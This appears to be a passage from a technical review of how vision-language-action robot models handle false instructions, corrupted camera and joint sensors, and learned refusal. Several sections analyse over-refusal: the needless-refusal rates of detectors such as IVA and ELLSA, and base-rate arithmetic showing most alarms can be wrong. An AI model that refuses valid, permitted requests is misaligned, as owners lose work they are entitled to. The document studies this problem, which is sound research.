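The best scale differed even between two versions of the same model, and at high scales the robot lost skills it already had. *Habilis-β* (2026), which lets the robot's operator set the scale, also warns that high values can make movements too aggressive. *ACG* (2025) says this kind of guidance is often unstable in VLA models because small differences in wording can greatly change the actions.

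Zhang and colleagues, who built ICBench, also developed Instruction-Guided Attention Recalibration (IGAR), which adjusts attention inside the network. Transformers often direct a large share of attention to a few tokens that carry little meaning, known as attention sinks. IGAR finds these tokens by their unusually large internal values. In selected attention heads, it cuts the attention on sinks within the text to 60% of its original level and spreads the rest over the other words. If a sink receives 20% of a head's attention, it keeps 12%, and the remaining 8% goes to words such as "white" and "bowl". According to the published formulas, the instruction's total share of attention stays the same. The researchers used another version for π0, which generates actions differently.

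The table shows how often robots completed the original LIBERO-Goal task despite a false or altered instruction, averaged over ICBench's four types of change. Lower rates are better.

| Model | Without IGAR | With IGAR |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 84.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 64.8% |
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 90.4% |

IGAR had little effect on π0.5. Across the three suites, it lowered completion by an average of 2.1 percentage points, and completion rose slightly in three of the twelve conditions. In LIBERO-Object, it reduced π0.5's success by 4.0 points with true instructions and by about 2.7 points with altered ones, so it did more harm than good. The gains for the other two models are larger, but they consist of tasks the robot failed to complete. As in the drawer trial, failure alone doesn't show that the robot recognised that an instruction was false.

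LangForce, from Lian and colleagues, changes the training. It adds a term that rewards the model when its action makes the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, l)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log P(l \mid a, o) - \log P(l \mid o)$$

The method gives no credit for an action that could be predicted from the scene alone. To estimate how predictable an action is with and without the instruction, it inserts 64 learned tokens and processes each example twice. In the first pass, the tokens come before the instruction and can draw only on the image, while in the second they come after it and can draw on both. The robot uses only the second arrangement, so the method adds no delay during operation.

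LangForce raised average success on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. The extra tokens alone accounted for 2.3 points of that gain. On the 24 humanoid tasks, it raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%. With LangForce, a real arm asked to pick out one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the same architecture without it. The instructions in all of these tests were feasible.

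Better data can have a similar effect. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible. Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of scenes in which the same instruction requires different movements, and a real arm's successes with objects in new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40 trials.

### Why no fixed weight is right

Fang and colleagues tested CAG on feasible instructions, where success meant completing the task, while Zhang and colleagues tested IGAR mostly on instructions with false premises, where success meant not completing it. Both methods give the instruction more influence, but a robot in a kitchen will receive both kinds of instruction and needs to carry out only the feasible ones.

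Suppose a robot is asked to put the dishes in the trash, an unusual but valid request. From the scene alone, its policy gives the usual bin a probability of 95% and the trash bin 5%, and the instruction multiplies the odds of the trash bin by 10. By Bayes' rule, the trash bin ends up with 34%, so the robot will probably disobey. The right correction is to give the words more weight. With a guidance scale of 2, the factor becomes 100 and the probability of the trash bin rises to 84%.

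Now suppose the owner asks for the white bowl when only a black bowl and a cup are in view. From the scene alone, the robot would fetch the black bowl with a probability of 95% and the cup with a probability of 5%. The word "bowl" favours the black bowl by a factor of 10, which raises its probability to 99.5% if the words have normal weight and 99.9% if they have double weight. If the cup happens to be white, a model that responds strongly to colour may fetch the cup instead. Changing the weight never makes the robot stop and report that there is no white bowl, because the calculation only divides probability among the available movements.

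Zhang, Li and colleagues give the two routes in π0.5 separate weights, strengthening the one through the image and suppressing the direct one. Success at handling moved objects in LIBERO-Object rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while ordinary LIBERO success fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. This is a better correction than CAG for instructions that can be carried out, but even with separate weights, the output is always a movement.

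Fang and colleagues suggest that future versions could adjust the guidance scale according to uncertainty or to disagreement between vision and language. But disagreement alone doesn't distinguish a request to throw away dishes from a request to fetch a white bowl that doesn't exist. Both instructions are improbable given what the camera shows, but the dishes and the trash bin are real. A robot has to check that the objects in an instruction exist before it can choose a sensible weight. If they don't, it needs a response other than a reweighted movement, so it also has to decide whether to move at all.

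## What do current models do when a sensor is wrong?

Checking an instruction against a camera image works only if the image is accurate. A hand can block the lens, or a communication fault can leave the robot receiving the same old frame repeatedly. The robot then has a correct instruction but a false reading, the reverse of the tests with false instructions. Researchers usually study this case by corrupting one of a model's inputs and recording what the robot does.

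### A black image and a frozen one

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two camera faults on π0.5 and GR00T in LIBERO. In a blackout, the image turns black. In a freeze, the camera keeps sending the frame from the moment the fault began. The robot has a scene camera, which views the whole table, and a wrist camera, which moves with the gripper. Only one camera failed at a time.

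The table shows results for π0.5 in LIBERO-Spatial, with 150 runs per row and the fault present from the start. "High force" means a contact force above 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kg, for at least five steps in a row.

| Faulty camera | Completed the task | Moved another object more than 2 cm | High force | Exceeded a joint's speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
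| Scene, black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Scene, frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist, black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist, frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

Success was low when the wrist image was black and lower when it was frozen. The physical results differed much more. With a black image, the robot mostly failed without doing damage, but with a frozen one it pressed hard on something in more than a third of runs.

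A frozen image looks normal, so the robot behaves normally at first. During the first 20 steps after the wrist camera's image froze, the robot's commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have without the fault. By steps 50 to 79, the two directions were essentially unrelated, probably because the image still shows the gripper short of its target, so the policy keeps commanding movement that the arm has already made.

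Once the robot is holding something, a black camera image may be worse than a frozen one. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs (six) with a black image and 2.0% (three) with a frozen one. With so few drops, the difference could be due to chance.

The robot's readings of its own position, known as proprioception, made up for some of the missing information. Suh and colleagues trained a version of each model without these readings. When the wrist image went black after the gripper had closed, that version of π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7% of runs, and GR00T's drop rate rose from 6.7% to 42.7%. But the readings hardly helped when the wrist image was frozen from the start. Success stayed near zero, and π0.5 touched other objects more often with the readings than without them.

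Position readings show the robot where its gripper is, but not where the bowl is. To test these two kinds of information separately, the researchers erased either most of the arm or the objects from one camera's image. With most of the arm erased from the scene camera's image, π0.5 succeeded in 18.7% of runs without position readings and 63.3% with them. With the objects erased from the wrist camera's image, it succeeded in only 2.7% of runs, with or without position readings, even though the scene camera still showed the objects.

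In a test on a real arm, π0.5 had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen scene image, and none when the wrist image was black or frozen. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the robot touched something it shouldn't have, which counting only completed tasks would not have shown.

Compensating for a bad image can also make a robot disturb other objects more often. When the researchers replaced the tokens of a black scene image with average tokens from normal images, π0.5's success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs in which it disturbed other objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that the black image had been suppressing movement, and that the model may treat the replacement as a valid image and act on it.

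Other models have the same weakness. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six models, three of which also predict how the scene will change. When one camera's images were delayed, frozen or replayed from earlier, average success was between 17% and 35%, compared with 92% or more under normal conditions.

### When the robot misreports its own position

False position readings can be almost harmless. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks and changed only the robot's hardware and setup. One test added random errors to the arm position reported to the model. With typical errors of 1 cm and 2 degrees, average success over eight models was 93.1%, compared with 93.2% without errors.

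The result changed when the error reached the controller, the conventional software that turns the model's commands into joint movements. The controller keeps its own estimate of the arm's position. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of LIBERO-Spatial runs when only the reported position was off by 2 cm, but in 47% when the controller's estimate was off by the same amount. With a 1 cm error in the controller's estimate, it succeeded in 89% of runs, and errors of 5 mm or less made no clear difference.

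The model can apparently locate the arm in the camera images, so it has little need for the reported arm position. The controller has no camera, so it moves the arm wrongly if its position estimate is wrong. A faulty sensor in a real joint would normally affect both the model and the controller, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, so the 96% result doesn't show that the robot could tolerate such a fault.

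The average over eight models also combines models that use the reported position with models that don't. NORA and MolmoAct never use it, so corrupting it can't affect them. Suh and colleagues note that the publicly released LIBERO version of π0.5 doesn't use it either, which could explain why π0.5 was unaffected, if that was the version tested. X-VLA does use it, because it outputs absolute hand positions, while most of the others output changes in position. With errors of 5 cm and 8 degrees, X-VLA's success rate fell from 97.6% to about 78%.

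The same design protected X-VLA from a different fault. When the researchers rotated the direction of every commanded movement, as happens if the camera and arm are badly calibrated to each other, X-VLA's average success rate was 96.8%, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 96.6% to 67.3%. A model that commands an absolute position can keep reducing the arm's remaining distance from it, whereas errors in commanded changes of position can add up.

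A camera that works correctly can also mislead a model. Moving the scene camera 20 degrees around the workspace and changing its distance by a factor of 1.2 cut average success to 44.8%. The images were accurate, but they no longer related to the arm's movements in the way the models had learned.

### A model that depends on its joints

PredVLA, a very small model with about 0.68 million trained parameters, shows the opposite pattern. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *PredVLA*, designed it to predict its own camera features and joint readings. The readings never enter the part that generates movement directly. Instead, the model adjusts its internal state to reduce the total

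$$E = \sum_t \left[\lambda_v\,\varepsilon_v(t) + \lambda_q\,\varepsilon_q(t) + C_t\right]$$

over the last 40 steps. Here $\varepsilon_v$ and $\varepsilon_q$ are the average squared errors in the visual and joint predictions, and $C_t$ is a penalty for moving the internal state away from what the model expected. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_q$ are both 1.

The researchers replaced some of the recent readings with readings from an unrelated run. Replacing half of the visual readings changed the success rate by less than 5 percentage points in each of three LIBERO suites. Replacing a quarter of the joint readings lowered it by 5.7 points in Spatial, 4.4 in Goal and 49.7 in Object.

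On LIBERO-Object, false joint readings harmed PredVLA far more than missing ones. Ignoring the joint readings lowered its score by 14.2 points, and running without any sensor correction lowered it by 12.2. Judging by its formula, false readings may do more harm because PredVLA, like a Kalman filter, corrects itself using the difference between a reading and a prediction, but has no gate to reject a reading that is too far off. The errors are squared, so a wildly wrong reading changes the internal state more than a slightly wrong one.

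PredVLA is far smaller than the other models, and the researchers tested it only in simulation, with a separate version for each suite. It still shows that robot models don't always rely on vision. X-VLA, PredVLA and OpenVLA-OFT depend on their position readings to very different degrees, so an engineer has to measure that dependence for each model and can't assume that a model will rely on whichever sensor is more accurate.

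Errors in a model's output are a more consistent problem. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, compared 17 kinds of disturbance and found that noise in the models' actions hurt performance most. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum reduced π0's success rate to 52.4%, and 5% made it fail completely. Noise in the camera images mattered mainly at high levels.

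### Why a second camera is not a second channel

In safety engineering, redundant channels can each do the same job, and the system compares their outputs and declares a fault when they differ. When a robot's two cameras feed a single VLA model, they usually meet none of these conditions, so the second camera is not a spare.

A wrist camera shows the object and the fingers up close, and a scene camera may not show them well enough to replace it. In *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut off cameras partway through kitchen tasks that π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 had been able to complete. Losing the one wrist camera could do more harm than losing both wider-view cameras.

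A robot that needs two working cameras is more likely to fail than one that needs a single camera. If each camera were faulty for one hour in a thousand, at unrelated times, the robot would be impaired for about two hours in a thousand.

The model also has no explicit step for comparing the images. The same weights process both, so an error in those weights can affect how the model interprets each one. Adding cameras can't remove this common-cause failure. The model outputs a movement whatever the images show, and it doesn't signal when the cameras disagree.

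*LIBERO-VPro* altered one camera's image and left the other unaltered, so that the two conflicted over how many objects there were, whether an object existed, where it was or what state it was in. Average success fell to between 52% and 70%, depending on the model. When the cameras disagree about whether the requested object exists, the instruction supports the unaltered one, because it presupposes that the object exists. This is the closest these experiments come to a correct instruction contradicting a false reading.

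Even the successful runs don't show that a model identified the correct camera. When a separate test hid the target object, the same models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of runs, probably because they had learned where the object usually was. *LIBERO-VPro* therefore treats its contradiction scores as diagnostic and doesn't count a high score as proof of robustness.

Designers can add an explicit comparison between real and predicted camera images, as Jiang, Xu and colleagues did in MINT. When a camera is lost, a flag marks it as missing and the model ignores its tokens. If the wide views are lost, a second network predicts them along with the wrist view. The wrist camera still works, so the system can compare its real image with the predicted one. If the two differ too much, the system stops using all the predicted views for the rest of the run. This check begins only when the system knows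 that a camera has stopped. A frozen camera still delivers frames, so the flag alone would not reveal the fault.

*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a monitor that checks whether the images and the robot's actions remain consistent. In its tests with frozen images, every run ended in what the paper classes as a timely safe failure. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (Jo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the arm. A small network infers from recent joint movements which joint, if any, is faulty, and another corrects the model's commands. With one joint locked, this raised π0.5's average success rate from 48.4% to 55.2%.

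### Voting without independent voters

Some VLA systems do hold a vote. Lin, Taherin and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Model Optimization for Real-Time Robotic Manipulation*, introduced one called VOTE. Because a model predicts actions in chunks, it has usually predicted the action for the present moment several times already, from earlier images. VOTE compares up to eight of these predictions, including the newest. It puts those that point in roughly the same direction as the newest into a group $M$ and the rest into a group $N$:

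$$\hat{a}_t = \begin{cases} \text{average of } M & \text{if } |M| > |N| \\ \text{average of } N & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Across three sets of simulated tests, the average success rate was 47.1% when the robot used only its newest prediction, 61.6% when it averaged all its predictions, and 64.5% with the vote. Most of the gain came from averaging, which smooths out random errors, and the vote added 2.9 points.

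The vote is among eight predictions that one network makes from images taken moments apart by the same camera. If that camera has been frozen for eight steps, all eight predictions come from the same image and will probably agree, as the two frozen sensors on the A320 did.

The vote can also reject the only correct prediction. Suppose someone moves the bowl, and the newest prediction points to its new position while the seven older ones point to the old position. The older predictions win the vote until five of the eight predictions come from images that show the move, so the robot acts on outdated information for four steps. The method also differs from a majority vote because the predictions in $N$ are grouped only by their disagreement with the newest one. Some may point left and others right, and their average could be a movement that matches none of them.

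### Touch, force and heat

Touch could reveal some camera faults, for example if the fingers feel an object that the image doesn't show. But most 2026 work on touch in VLA models tries to add it without harming what the model can already do. *AT-VLA* (2026) found that feeding touch or force readings into the action generator throughout a task significantly reduced performance. *Tactile-WAM* (2026) describes a related problem, "tactile pollution", in which occasional touch events disturb the visual processing that the model learned earlier. To prevent this, it lets the part of the network that generates actions use touch but blocks the visual part from using it.

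Other designs set in advance when the model uses touch. *TacVLA* (2026) activates touch tokens only while the robot is in contact with something. *T-WLA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses recent touch readings to correct a chunk of actions between camera updates, which addresses the blind spot while the robot carries out the chunk. With *T-WLA*, a touch sensor stuck at a high value could presumably spoil a good chunk.

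No published test appears to pair a false touch or force reading with a correct image or instruction. None of the experiments described here corrupts a thermal reading either, so they don't show what a VLA model would do if its owner correctly said the burner was off but a stuck sensor indicated that it was hot.

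## Can a robot be taught to notice a conflict and refuse or ask?

Training data made up only of completed tasks contains no refusals, so several groups have added some. They change the instructions in ordinary demonstrations so that a premise is false, then train the model to reject those instructions. This works much better than prompting an ordinary VLA model to check premises, which Hou and colleagues found doesn't reliably help. The trained systems reject nearly all the instructions with false premises in the groups' own tests, but it is less clear how often they would reject valid ones.

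### Training on false instructions

*Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Instruct-Verify-and-Act (IVA). It is based on LLARVA, a VLA model that outputs the next movement and a predicted path for the gripper. IVA can also reply in words.

The training data contain two kinds of false instruction. The first names a plausible object that is absent, such as a safe when the scene contains a jar. The correct reply is to say that there is no safe in view and ask whether the user means the jar. The second is absurd, such as "open the top elephant", and the correct response is to say that there is no elephant and end the task. About 65% of the training episodes included the first kind, in a tenth of their steps, and about 20% included the second.

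In tests on nine simulated tasks, IVA detected all of the plausible false premises and an average of 95.6% of the absurd ones. LLARVA, which was trained only on true instructions, detected none. When the instructions were true, IVA completed 42.7% of the tasks and LLARVA completed 38.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The overall score averages the rates of refusal and task completion, so IVA scored 50% on the jar task even though it never closed a jar.

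IVA failed on 57% of the true instructions, and some of those failures may have been needless refusals, which the published scores don't separate from failed movements. IVA may also have learned a new shortcut. If a scene with a jar always comes with the same task, the model can reject any instruction that doesn't mention a jar, without checking whether the named object is there. It would then refuse a valid request for something else on the table.

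*RationalVLA* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses two networks. A vision-language model processes the instruction and the image, then outputs a token for either acting or rejecting. If it chooses to act, it also passes a list of numbers to the second network, which uses them as the goal of the movement, but if it rejects the instruction, it passes only zeros, which stops the arm. The training set has 14,253 defective instructions. Most are valid instructions with words changed, for example to ask for an orange block when there is only a blue one, and others request something dangerous or irrelevant.

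In the main test, the robot receives a defective instruction and then five valid ones in unfamiliar wording. The defective instruction doesn't count towards the score, but acting on it can cause later tasks to fail. For example, when asked for an orange block that wasn't there, RoboFlamingo, an older VLA model, put the red block in a cabinet. It then failed the next task, which was to lift the red block from the table.

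| System | First valid task, no defective instruction | First valid task, after a defective instruction | All five valid tasks, after a defective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement policy alone | 65.2% | 43.7% | 3.0% |
| RoboFlamingo | 62.0% | 46.0% | 5.0% |
| Same movement policy, with GPT-4o as a checker | 65.2% | 64.3% | 6.2% |
| RationalVLA | 80.9% | 74.3% | 20.7% |

RationalVLA had the highest success rates, but the defective instruction lowered its success on the first valid task by 6.6 percentage points. The system with GPT-4o as a separate checker lost 0.9 points, although GPT-4o had no training on these instructions. The first column assumes that the checker makes no difference when every instruction is valid. Most of RationalVLA's lead therefore comes from understanding unfamiliar wording, and the separate checker limited the drop in success at least as well.

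The results on a real arm fit this explanation. With valid instructions such as "Elevate the Citrullus lanatus specimen" (lift the watermelon), RationalVLA succeeded in 85.0% of trials and the GPT-4o system in 16.7%. When an impossible instruction came before a valid one, the rates fell to 80.0% and 8.3%.

*End-to-End Listen, Look, Speak and Act* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents ELLSA, a model trained to refuse aloud. One of its networks handles speech and text, another handles images and actions, and attention connects the two. Each second, ELLSA takes in a second of sound and new camera images, and outputs a second of movement and either a few words or silence. It listens while it moves, so a user can interrupt it. In tests with commands such as "Hold it right there", it stopped 94.3% of the time.

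ELLSA learned to reject instructions by training on 1,693 examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it rejected all 160 defective instructions in its test. It also gave reasons, which Wang and colleagues didn't formally assess. It began acting promptly on 99% of valid instructions, so it needlessly refused at most 1% of them. This is better evidence than IVA's scores, but the valid instructions came from the LIBERO tasks used in training. A model that refused every unfamiliar instruction, including one to put the dishes in the trash, would have done just as well.

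### Searching before refusing

IVA and RationalVLA can reject an instruction based on a single camera view. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes accurate images, so a hand over the lens could lead it to report that a bowl is missing. Even when the camera works, a plate that seems to be missing may be hidden behind a kettle.

*VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes searching part of the task. In this benchmark, a simulated robot moves between viewpoints in scans of real buildings. It has to reach a named room, look for an object, and report either that it found the object or that the object is not there. Half the instructions are valid, and the other half are false. To create the false ones, a language model replaced the object in a valid instruction with something plausible, and a vision model checked that the new object was absent from the room.

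The simplest approach is to add "not found" to an existing navigation model's list of actions. Su and colleagues explain why such a model can give up too early. Many routes through a room are reasonable, and the demonstrations the model imitates don't clearly signal when a search is complete, so it learns little about when to stop. Small errors also take it to views that the demonstrations don't cover, where its decisions become less reliable.

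Their main score penalises unsupported reports:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i^r\, S_i^d\, C_i\, \frac{\min(p_i, \ell_i)}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

For each run, $S^r$ is 1 if the robot reaches the right room and $S^d$ is 1 if its final report is correct. $C$ is the share of the room's objects that the robot saw. The last factor compares the length of the robot's search, $p$, with that of a reference search, $\ell$. A robot scores 0.4 if it reports correctly after seeing 80% of the objects on a search half as long as the reference.

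DUET, a navigation model with the added action, scored 4.2 out of 100. Su and colleagues' own system, ROAM, scored 6.1. ROAM uses DUET to reach the room and then a language model to direct the search. It can report "not found" only after it has searched enough, has nowhere left to look, or has used up its allowed steps. ROAM's score is low partly because it reached the right room in only 58.6% of runs. When it did, its report was correct about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This version used GPT-3.5, so a current language model might do considerably better.

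Of ROAM's false "not found" reports, 55.7% happened because it failed to reach the right room, 31.0% because of problems recognising the object, and 13.3% because of the way it searched. So when the robot reports that there is no plate in the kitchen, it may be in another room.

Bayes' rule shows how thorough a search has to be. Su and colleagues cite a memory study in which people gave the wrong location for about one object in seven. If the owner is wrong that often, then before the robot looks, the odds are 6 to 1 that the plate is in the kitchen. Suppose that a plate in the kitchen is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, and that the robot always recognises it. If the robot searches 80% of the kitchen without finding the plate, the odds fall to 1.2 to 1, so the plate is still more likely to be there than not. After 95%, the probability that it is there is 23%.

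### Missed conflicts and needless refusals

A detector can miss a conflict, so the robot acts on a false instruction, or raise a false alarm, so the robot refuses a valid one. Sensitivity is the proportion of false instructions that the detector catches, and specificity is the proportion of valid instructions that it accepts. Making a detector flag conflicts more readily usually raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

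Suppose a robot receives 10,000 instructions, of which 1% are false, and its detector has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. It correctly refuses 95 of the 100 false instructions, but it also refuses 495 of the 9,900 valid ones. Of its 590 refusals, 84% are wrong. An owner would soon learn to override the robot's refusals, including the 95 correct ones.

The result depends on the base rate, the proportion of instructions that are false. The table keeps sensitivity at 95%.

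| Specificity | Wrong refusals if 1% of instructions are false | Wrong refusals if one in seven is false |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 84% | 24% |
| 99% | 51% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 9% | 0.6% |

The true base rate of conflicts for household robots is unknown. The figure of one in seven comes from people recalling where objects were, and owners probably make fewer mistakes about things they can see. At a base rate of 1%, a specificity of 99%, the worst possible for ELLSA, would still make about half of its refusals wrong. Showing with 95% confidence that specificity is at least 99.9% would take about 3,000 valid instructions with no needless refusals, whereas IVA's entire test had 225 episodes.

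Training can make needless refusals more likely, because false instructions are usually much more common in the training data than in a home. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of true and false instructions gives an instruction an 80% chance of being false, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of instructions are false in use, the correct probability is about 4%. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that their training mixture may not match how often instructions are false in real use.

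Asking is often a better response to an alarm than refusing. In the example with 590 alarms, an instruction that triggers one has a 16% chance of being false. Asking is worthwhile if acting on a false instruction would be at least six times as bad as bothering the owner. Putting plastic on a hot burner is easily that bad, but fetching a bowl of the wrong colour may not be.

### Using conformal prediction to decide when to ask

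A robot could ask whenever its confidence falls below some fixed level, such as 80%, but models' stated confidence is often wrong. Conformal prediction instead sets the level using cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues applied it to robot planners in 2023 with a system called KnowNo. *CovNav* (2026) describes KnowNo as asking for help when more than one option remains plausible.

The method needs $n$ calibration cases in which people have marked the right action. The model gives each possible action $y$ in situation $x$ a confidence $f(x,y)$. The designer chooses an error budget $\varepsilon$, the largest acceptable chance of leaving out the right action. The procedure is:

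$$s_i = 1 - f(x_i, y_i), \qquad \hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil\text{-th smallest } s_i, \qquad C(x) = \{\,y : f(x,y) \ge 1-\hat{q}\,\}$$

The score $s_i$ is high when the model has little confidence in the right action. With 99 calibration cases and an error budget of 10%, $\hat{q}$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.3.

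Suppose the owner is standing across the counter from the robot and asks for the bowl on the left burner. The model assigns a confidence of 0.55 to the burner on the robot's left, 0.40 to the one on its right, and 0.05 to declining. Two options reach 0.3, so the robot asks which burner the owner means. If the owner walks round to the robot's side and the confidences change to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, only one option reaches 0.3, so the robot acts.

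If the new case is like the old ones, the set $C(x)$ contains the right action with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, however poor the model is. With 99 old cases, for example, the new case's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor model leaves more options in the set, so the robot asks more often, and the error budget $\varepsilon$ does not limit the number of questions.

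The argument about ranks requires the calibration cases and the cases the robot meets in use to be exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their joint probability. If the designer calibrates the system in a laboratory with working cameras and sensible instructions, the guarantee doesn't extend to a kitchen with a frozen camera. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the simple confidence score with a learned one that takes the context into account, but its guarantee still depends on exchangeability.

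*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the guarantee is also marginal, meaning it holds on average over all cases. If 1% of instructions are false and the error budget is 10%, a robot could carry out every false instruction and still meet the guarantee. To avoid this, designers can calibrate separately on false instructions, but they need enough realistic examples. They must also include declining among the options, since otherwise a false instruction may have no right answer.

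KnowNo's successors extend the method to longer tasks. If a task has ten independent decisions and the prediction set for each has a 10% chance of leaving out the right action, the chance that all ten sets contain the right action is only 35%. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole sequences of decisions, so that the allowed error rate applies to the whole task. *CPNav* (2026) applies prediction sets to each navigation action during a search for an object. According to *CovNav*, Ren and colleagues later used the size of the set to decide whether a robot should explore further before answering a question, although this doesn't by itself establish that an object is absent.

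### What commercial models report

Google DeepMind has published a series of safety tests named after Isaac Asimov, whose stories gave robots laws to follow. The first version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), tested whether general AI models recognise physically unsafe situations and actions. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

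- Injury tests whether a model recognises risks and their severity.
- Constraints tests whether it respects the limits of a particular robot, such as how far it can reach or how much force it may use.
- Video tests whether it notices danger as a situation develops.

The constraints part comes closest to the conflicts discussed here, because a robot can be told to do something its body can't safely do. *ARC* (2026) reports that every major model tested in 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a violation rate of at least 30% when it had to account for the robot's limits, physics and images together. Newer models have since replaced these.

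In ASIMOV-Agentic, the July 2026 version, the reasoning model must refuse unsafe tool calls as well as judge feasibility and ask for help, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). A tool call is a request to run a function, such as one that moves the robot. Google reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed only once the area was clear. The launch announcements give no ASIMOV-Agentic scores and refer readers to a separate technical report, so they don't show how often the model misses an impossible instruction or refuses a possible one.

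Some conflicts call for a response between obeying and refusing, such as moving more slowly when a person is nearby. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models that direct a humanoid and found that most failed to work out the right reduced speed. It recommends enforcing such limits with fixed rules.

Google doesn't present its own models as a sufficient safeguard. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes stopping near people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card for its reasoning model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits using the model in safety-critical work, including settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which would seem to cover a kitchen with a hot stove.

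## When should the instruction prevail, and who may insist?

The owner says the left burner is off, but the sensor reads "hot". Given both, there is a 22% chance that the burner is hot. The owner is probably right, but the robot still shouldn't put the plastic bowl on the burner. The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as how likely it is. It also depends on who is speaking, because an owner may accept some risks that a visitor may not.

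### From a probability to an action

Suppose a melted bowl or a fire counts as a loss of 100 and a short pause as a loss of 1. If $p$ is the probability that the burner is hot, going ahead has an average, or expected, loss of $100p$. At 22% that is 22, against 1 for pausing, so the robot should pause. More generally, if the harm costs $L$ and the pause costs $c$, pausing is better when $pL > c$, which gives a threshold:

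$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

The threshold for pausing here is 1%, so the robot should pause at any probability in the 22% to 93% range produced earlier by changing the assumed error rates. The owner's word would justify going ahead despite a single hot reading only if the owner were right about burners 99.8% of the time, rather than 95%.

The threshold for asking a question is much higher when a mistake matters less. If fetching the wrong bowl is twice as bad as asking, the robot should ask only when the instruction is more likely to be false than true.

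A pause also gives the robot time to take another reading. If the sensor's errors are random, a "cold" reading lowers the probability to 0.3%, and the robot can go ahead. If the sensor may be stuck, the robot should check the knob or ask.

The rule compares only the actions that the designer has listed, so the list must include moving back to the counter in case the arm is already holding the bowl over the burner. Someone also has to choose the losses. Owners can decide how much their own bowls are worth, but they should not set the loss from a fire alone, because it could spread to the neighbours.

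### A robot at the edge of a table

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, wrote explicit rules for accepting and rejecting instructions. They start from five "felicity conditions", which must hold before a robot accepts an instruction:

- Knowledge: does the robot know how to do it?
- Capacity: is the robot physically able to do it, both now and normally?
- Goal priority and timing: can it do it right now?
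- Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do this?
- Normative permissibility: would doing it violate any norm?

None of these asks directly whether the instruction's premises are true. A missing bowl would presumably show up as a failure of capacity.

The last two conditions become logical rules. A robot $\alpha$ adopts a goal $\varphi$ if it has an obligation to pursue it and no permission to leave it undone:

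$$\text{obl}(\alpha,\varphi) \wedge \neg\,\text{per}(\alpha,\neg\varphi) \Rightarrow \text{goal}(\alpha,\varphi)$$

A supervisor's wishes create an obligation for ordinary goals, but only an administrator's wishes do so for goals that the designer has reserved for administrators. Every agent has permission not to take an unsafe action, meaning one that could harm anyone, including the robot. An unsafe instruction therefore does not satisfy the rule, even when it comes from someone with the required authority.

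Briggs and Scheutz tried the rules on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a table. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. Then the person said, "I will catch you." The robot said "Okay" and walked off the table at the next order.

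The promise didn't change the sonar reading or the robot's belief that there was no support ahead. It changed what followed from that belief. The relevant rule, in simplified form, is

$$\text{no support ahead} \wedge \text{no known exception} \Rightarrow \text{walking forward may harm the robot}$$

The promise supplied an exception, so the robot no longer concluded that walking forward could harm it. In the Bayesian calculation for the burner, the owner's sentence changes the probability that the measured fact is true. The promise changes only the fact's consequence. The owner could do the same in the kitchen by saying, "That bowl is heatproof." The burner would be just as likely to be hot, but the heat would matter much less.

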